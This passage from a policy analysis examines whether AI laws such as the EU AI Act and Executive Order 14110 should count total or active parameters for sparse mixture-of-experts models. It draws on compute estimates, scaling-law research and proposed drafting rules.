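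Estimates from chip hours can also mislead. At 50% utilisation, which the European Commission assumes in its examples, they give 5.0·10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit speed but 9.9·10^24 with the 8-bit speed, 1% below the threshold. The Commission wants providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so the 8-bit speed isn't wrong in itself. But the assumed utilisation would be too high, since 3.3·10^24 FLOP is about 17% of the 8-bit maximum.

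The Commission's guidelines offer the formula only for "some dense" large language models and define P as "the total number of model parameters". For neural networks in general, the Commission multiplies the number of passes made in training by the number of operations in a full pass, which leaves out idle experts, so a careful provider would get the right answer for a sparse model. But the guidelines have no worked example for such a model and do not explain what P should be for one. A provider that applied the definition of P to DeepSeek-V3 would wrongly conclude that the model was far above the threshold.

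The Commission's broader count of cumulative compute doesn't change the result either. Extending the model to longer texts took 4% of the chip hours, and later training took far less. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on 1.5 million examples, some generated by its other models. If each example had 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek discarded 99 drafts for every one it kept, generating all the drafts with a model of this size would have taken about 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the main training run.

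### The same model under the other tests

The choice of count matters less for DeepSeek-V3 under the lower thresholds.

| Test | Using 671 billion total | Using 37 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 98: at least 1 billion parameters | Met | Met |
| Commission guidelines: above 10^23 FLOP | Met | Met |
| Executive Order 14110: "tens of billions" of parameters | Met | Met |
| Model Documentation Form: size band | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 15 to 50 billion |
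| AI Act: above 10^25 FLOP | Met, wrongly | Not met |

The form asks for the total, so the band from 500 billion to a trillion is the correct one.

Smaller sparse models can meet the executive order's parameter condition by total parameters but not by active parameters, the ones used for each token. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, for example, has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token. The AI educator Sebastian Raschka lists both counts for 75 sparse models in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*. If "tens of billions" starts at 10 billion, 23 of these models meet the condition only by total parameters. Only one model on the list, ZAYA1-8B, has counts on opposite sides of the one-billion threshold in recital 98 and several American bills, with 8.4 billion total parameters and 760 million active ones.

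The order refers to a model that "contains" the parameters, which favours counting the total. The Commerce Department's report on open weights didn't discuss which count to use, although it classified a sparse model, Mixtral 8x7b, as a dual-use foundation model. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion per token. (Its name suggests 56 billion, but that figure counts the attention parameters shared by the eight experts eight times.) If "tens" meant at least 20 billion, Mixtral would have qualified only by its total.

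### The largest open-weight sparse models of 2026

The largest open-weight models of 2026 use only about 3% to 6% of their parameters for each token. The rows below come from Raschka's list, except for Mistral Large 4, whose two parameter counts come from *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The last two columns use the formula to show how many training tokens each model would need to reach 10^25 FLOP, first with active parameters (correct) and then with total parameters (incorrect).

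| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Tokens to 10^25 FLOP, active | Tokens to 10^25 FLOP, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 34 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 4.1% | 40 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
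| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 52 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| Ling 2.6 | 1 trillion | 63 billion | 6.3% | 26 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 4.9% | 34 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% | 41 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% | 40 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Tencent Hy4-preview | 770 billion | 49 billion | 6.4% | 34 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
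| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | 42 trillion | 2.2 trillion |

Total and per-token parameter counts rank the models differently. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 60% more parameters than Ling 2.6 but uses fewer per token. A provider that used the total in the formula would calculate that any of these models crossed the EU's threshold after about 2 trillion training tokens, roughly a seventh of what DeepSeek-V3 trained on.

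Estimating training compute from chip hours requires neither parameter count. Franzen reports that Mistral trained Large 4 for roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each capable of about 2.5·10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. This gives 2.6·10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation and about 10^25 at 20%, so the model probably crossed the threshold. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral also trained it for three more weeks before releasing the weights on 29 October.

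### Which count predicts performance

Total and active parameters both matter for performance. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models, some of them dense, on 130 billion tokens each. The models covered six base sizes, three routing methods and between 2 and 512 experts, with up to 200 billion total parameters. The researchers could predict a model's loss from its total parameters and its compute per token, which depends on the active parameters. The same formula worked when they changed the number of experts per token. In one case, a model with 128 experts that used 5 million parameters per token performed as well as a dense model with 55 million.

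Extra experts helped less as the base model grew. For the best of the three routing methods, Clark and colleagues calculated that the benefit would disappear at about 900 billion active parameters, though they expected this point to rise with more training data. They trained their models on 130 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, so we can infer little about current models from the exact figure.

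A newer study gives more weight to total parameters. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed number of tokens. Total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in loss, compared with 64% for active parameters alone. Total parameters combined with the ratio of all experts to active ones explained 98%. Liew and colleagues warn that they tested only small and medium-sized models. They also fixed the amount of training data rather than the compute, so models with more active parameters took more compute to train.

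In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that sparser models reached a lower loss when training compute was fixed. The best of these models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, which left enough compute to train on more tokens. When the researchers also fixed the total parameter count, an intermediate level of sparsity was best, because a small model with too few active parameters did too little computation per token.

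In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) of Amazon report a similar result at a larger scale, using a formula fitted to sparse models with up to 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed amount of compute, the predicted loss kept falling as models became sparser, up to the sparsest designs in their range, in which about 98.5% of the parameters are idle for any given token. But very sparse models use chips less efficiently, so on a real cluster a somewhat denser model can reach a lower loss.

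This evidence weakens Heim and Koessler's argument that a compute threshold already captures model size. They limit the argument to a given architecture, and the number of experts is part of the architecture. A developer can usually improve a model by adding experts with almost no extra compute, and a regulator who sees only the compute will miss the change. But as Heim and Koessler warn, the parameter count can also grow without a matching gain in capability. *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs* (2025) notes that some sparse designs can have nearly 100 times as many total parameters as a dense baseline.

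Sparse designs also make a compute threshold more lenient. In an example from *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), a sparse model needs 40% less compute to match the best dense model trained with 10^20 FLOP, and the reduction grows with model size. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models to measure this advantage. They tested their predictions with a sparse model that used 0.85 billion parameters per token. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, using about a seventh of the compute. If reductions of this size held for much larger models, a sparse model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match a dense one trained with 1.7·10^25 to 7·10^25 FLOP.

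The best count may also depend on the task. Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same loss and found that sparse ones did as well as denser ones on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but worse on reading comprehension. They suspect the sparse models do too little computation per token for such tasks. Letting models write out their reasoning helped sparse ones more than dense ones with a similar active count, which fits that explanation.

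In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 beat two dense models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B, on most benchmarks, but its reading comprehension results were mixed. It outscored both on DROP, but on RACE, a set of questions from English exams, it scored well below Llama and about the same as Qwen.

### The geometric-mean rule

Users of open-weight models often convert a sparse model into a "dense equivalent" by taking the geometric mean of its two counts. For DeepSeek-V3, that gives

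√(671 · 37) ≈ 158 billion parameters

The rule is appealing because it would put sparse and dense models on a single scale that a law could use, but the evidence for it is mixed.

DeepSeek-V2, the company's previous model, has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion per token, so the rule gives about 70 billion. That makes Qwen2.5 72B a good dense model for comparison. In DeepSeek's tests, V2 was better at predicting text and recalling facts (80% against 72% on TriviaQA), but worse at mathematics (43% against 54% on MATH) and programming. The two may be similar overall, but a single number doesn't show differences that a regulator might care about. The rule seems to give too low a figure for V3, which predicted text almost as well as Llama 3.1 405B and beat it on most benchmarks, though better data and training methods could also explain this.

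Tian and colleagues trained both models on the same data, so their comparison is cleaner. The rule would give 6.1 billion only if the sparse model had about 44 billion parameters in total. The largest of their roughly 300 models had 28 billion, so the rule probably gives too low a figure here too.

Liew and colleagues' results come closer to the rule. Their fitted equation is

loss ∝ total^−0.052 · experts^0.023 · active experts^−0.018

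When nearly all of a model's parameters are in its experts, the geometric mean rule implies exponents of 0.026 and −0.026 for the last two terms. The fitted values are a little smaller, so the rule slightly overstates the penalty for sparsity in this range of small models.

Clark and colleagues derived their own conversion, called the effective parameter count. The table uses their published coefficients for models with 64 experts in every other layer, whose total parameter count is about 22 times the active count.

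| Active parameters | Total parameters | Clark and colleagues' dense equivalent | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 220 million | About 70 million | 47 million |
| 1 billion | 22 billion | About 3 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 100 billion | 2.2 trillion | About 150 billion | 470 billion |

The base size in the bottom row is far outside the range they tested. Still, their formula gives a higher figure than the geometric mean for small models and a lower one for large models, so no fixed rule based on the two counts could match it at every size.

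*Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a similar rule to decide how long to train its models. The rule multiplies only the expert parameters by the square root of the active fraction and counts the rest in full, which would give about 133 billion parameters for DeepSeek-V3. The paper presents the rule as an intuition and doesn't test it.

"Dense equivalent" can also mean the dense model that costs as much to run. Epoch AI estimates that a model that uses one in eight of its experts costs about as much to run at high speed as a dense model half its total size. This is much more than its active count would imply, because a provider serves many users at once and their tokens go to different experts, so the chips have to read most of the weights. When speed matters less, chips can process larger batches of tokens, and the cost follows the active count more closely. The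 same sparse model therefore has different dense equivalents for capability, fast service and slow service.

### Other parameters that are hard to count

Whether a parameter count includes embeddings matters more for sparse models, because embeddings are a larger share of their active parameters. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a small model with an embedding table at the input and another table, at the output, that converts lists of numbers back into tokens, each with 98.5 million parameters. The model looks up a row in the input table, which takes no multiplication, but it uses the whole output table to score every possible next token.

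| What the count includes | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,010 million | 302 million |
| Everything except the input table | 912 million | 204 million |
| Everything except both tables | 813 million | 105 million |

The model reaches the one billion parameters in recital 98 only if the count includes both embedding tables. For compute, the middle row is the most accurate, because the output table requires arithmetic and the input table doesn't. The Commission's guidelines are inconsistent on this point. They define P as all parameters, but a footnote equates 6 · P · D with the compute that excludes embeddings. The difference is negligible for a trillion-parameter model, but not for one near one billion.

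Some recent models have much larger lookup tables, which store information about short sequences of tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a core of 125 billion parameters, plus 51 billion in such a table and 4 billion in modules that predict several tokens ahead. Raschka calculates the model's active share from the core alone. A law that applied above 150 billion parameters would cover the model only if the lookup table counted toward the total.

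Even the active parameter count of a sparse model may not be a single number. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating an answer. Its total parameter count is 552 billion without its lookup tables and 748 billion with them.

Extra prediction modules also make it unclear which parts belong to the model. DeepSeek-V3 has a module that learns to predict one token further ahead. The module improves training, but the model can run without it. DeepSeek discards the module when comparing models' performance, although users can keep it to speed up answers. Training compute should include the module whether or not it is kept, because it helped to update the model's parameters.

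The number of active experts is usually a setting. Setting DeepSeek-V3 to use four routed experts per token instead of eight would cut its active parameters from 37 billion to about 27 billion without changing any weights. The model would probably perform worse, but a company trying to stay below a threshold on active parameters could use the lower setting for the official count.

Shared weights cause the opposite problem, because a model that reuses them can do more arithmetic than its parameter count suggests. Suppose a dense model has a billion parameters and runs each layer four times per token. After 10 trillion training tokens, 6 · P · D gives 6·10^22 FLOP, which is below the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, but the actual compute is about 2.4·10^23 FLOP, well above it. Using one embedding table for both input and output is a simpler kind of sharing that reduces the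 parameter count but not the arithmetic.

Companies often fine-tune a large model by adding an adapter, a small set of new parameters, and leaving the original ones unchanged. An adapter with 100 million parameters on a 70-billion-parameter dense model adds less than 0.2% to the total. But the adapter's size is a poor guide to the compute for fine-tuning. Each token still passes forward through the whole model, and the error passes back through it. Only the calculation of changes to the original weights is unnecessary, so the cost is about 4 FLOP per original parameter per token:

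4 · (70·10^9) · (10^9) = 2.8·10^20 FLOP for a billion tokens

If the company put only the adapter's parameters into the usual formula, it would get 6·10^17 FLOP, almost 500 times too low. It could also merge the adapter into the original weights, which would return the parameter count to exactly 70 billion.

### Drafting a clearer test

The simplest fix for documentation is to require both total and active parameter counts, which many developers of sparse models already publish. Raschka explains that in the name Qwen3 30B-A3B, "30B" is the approximate total and "A3B" is the approximate number of active parameters. The European Commission could add a line to its form. It could also use its power to amend the Act's annexes to require both counts from providers that haven't signed the Code of Practice.

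Providers would still need a rule for each count. A workable version might be:

- **Total parameters:** every distinct learned value in the model as released, counted once, including embeddings and lookup tables. The provider lists separately any modules that the model can run without.
- **Active parameters:** the parameters the model multiplies to process one token at its standard settings. If reading and writing use different numbers, the provider gives both. It also states whether any layers run more than once.

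Under this rule, the provider of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would report a total of 176 billion parameters and list the 4 billion in its prediction modules separately. Two companies with the same model would report the same numbers, and an inspector with the weight files could check the total. The rule wouldn't settle every case, since a company could still choose convenient standard settings.

A threshold is harder to draft because lawmakers have to choose between the total and active parameter counts. Using both doesn't avoid the choice, because the active count is never larger than the total. A rule that covers a model if either count exceeds the threshold is a test of the total, and a rule that requires both to exceed it is a test of the active count.

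The choice between total and active parameters should depend on the rule's purpose. The total is the better measure if lawmakers want to know how much memory a model needs and who could run stolen weights. The active count is better for estimating how much compute each answer takes. Neither measures capability well enough, although the total at least reflects the benefit of extra experts. A threshold on active parameters would ignore that benefit, so a developer could keep adding experts without crossing it. A threshold on the total would put sparse models under stricter rules than dense ones of similar ability, which might push developers towards designs that need more compute per answer.

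A threshold based on dense equivalents would avoid this bias in principle. But researchers would first have to agree on a conversion that accounts for model size, training data and the routing method. A company could dispute every coefficient, and regulators would have to revise the conversion whenever designs changed.

Whether a law counts total or active parameters matters much less when its threshold is low. Almost any large sparse model has at least a billion of both, so American lawmakers who copy that figure could leave the term "parameters" undefined with little harm. They would need to specify which count they meant if they set the threshold at 10 billion.

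The compute formula is the easiest part to correct. When the Commission next revises its guidelines, it could define P as the number of parameters used per token and add DeepSeek-V3 as a worked example. This would not require amending the Act, and the results for dense models would stay the same.
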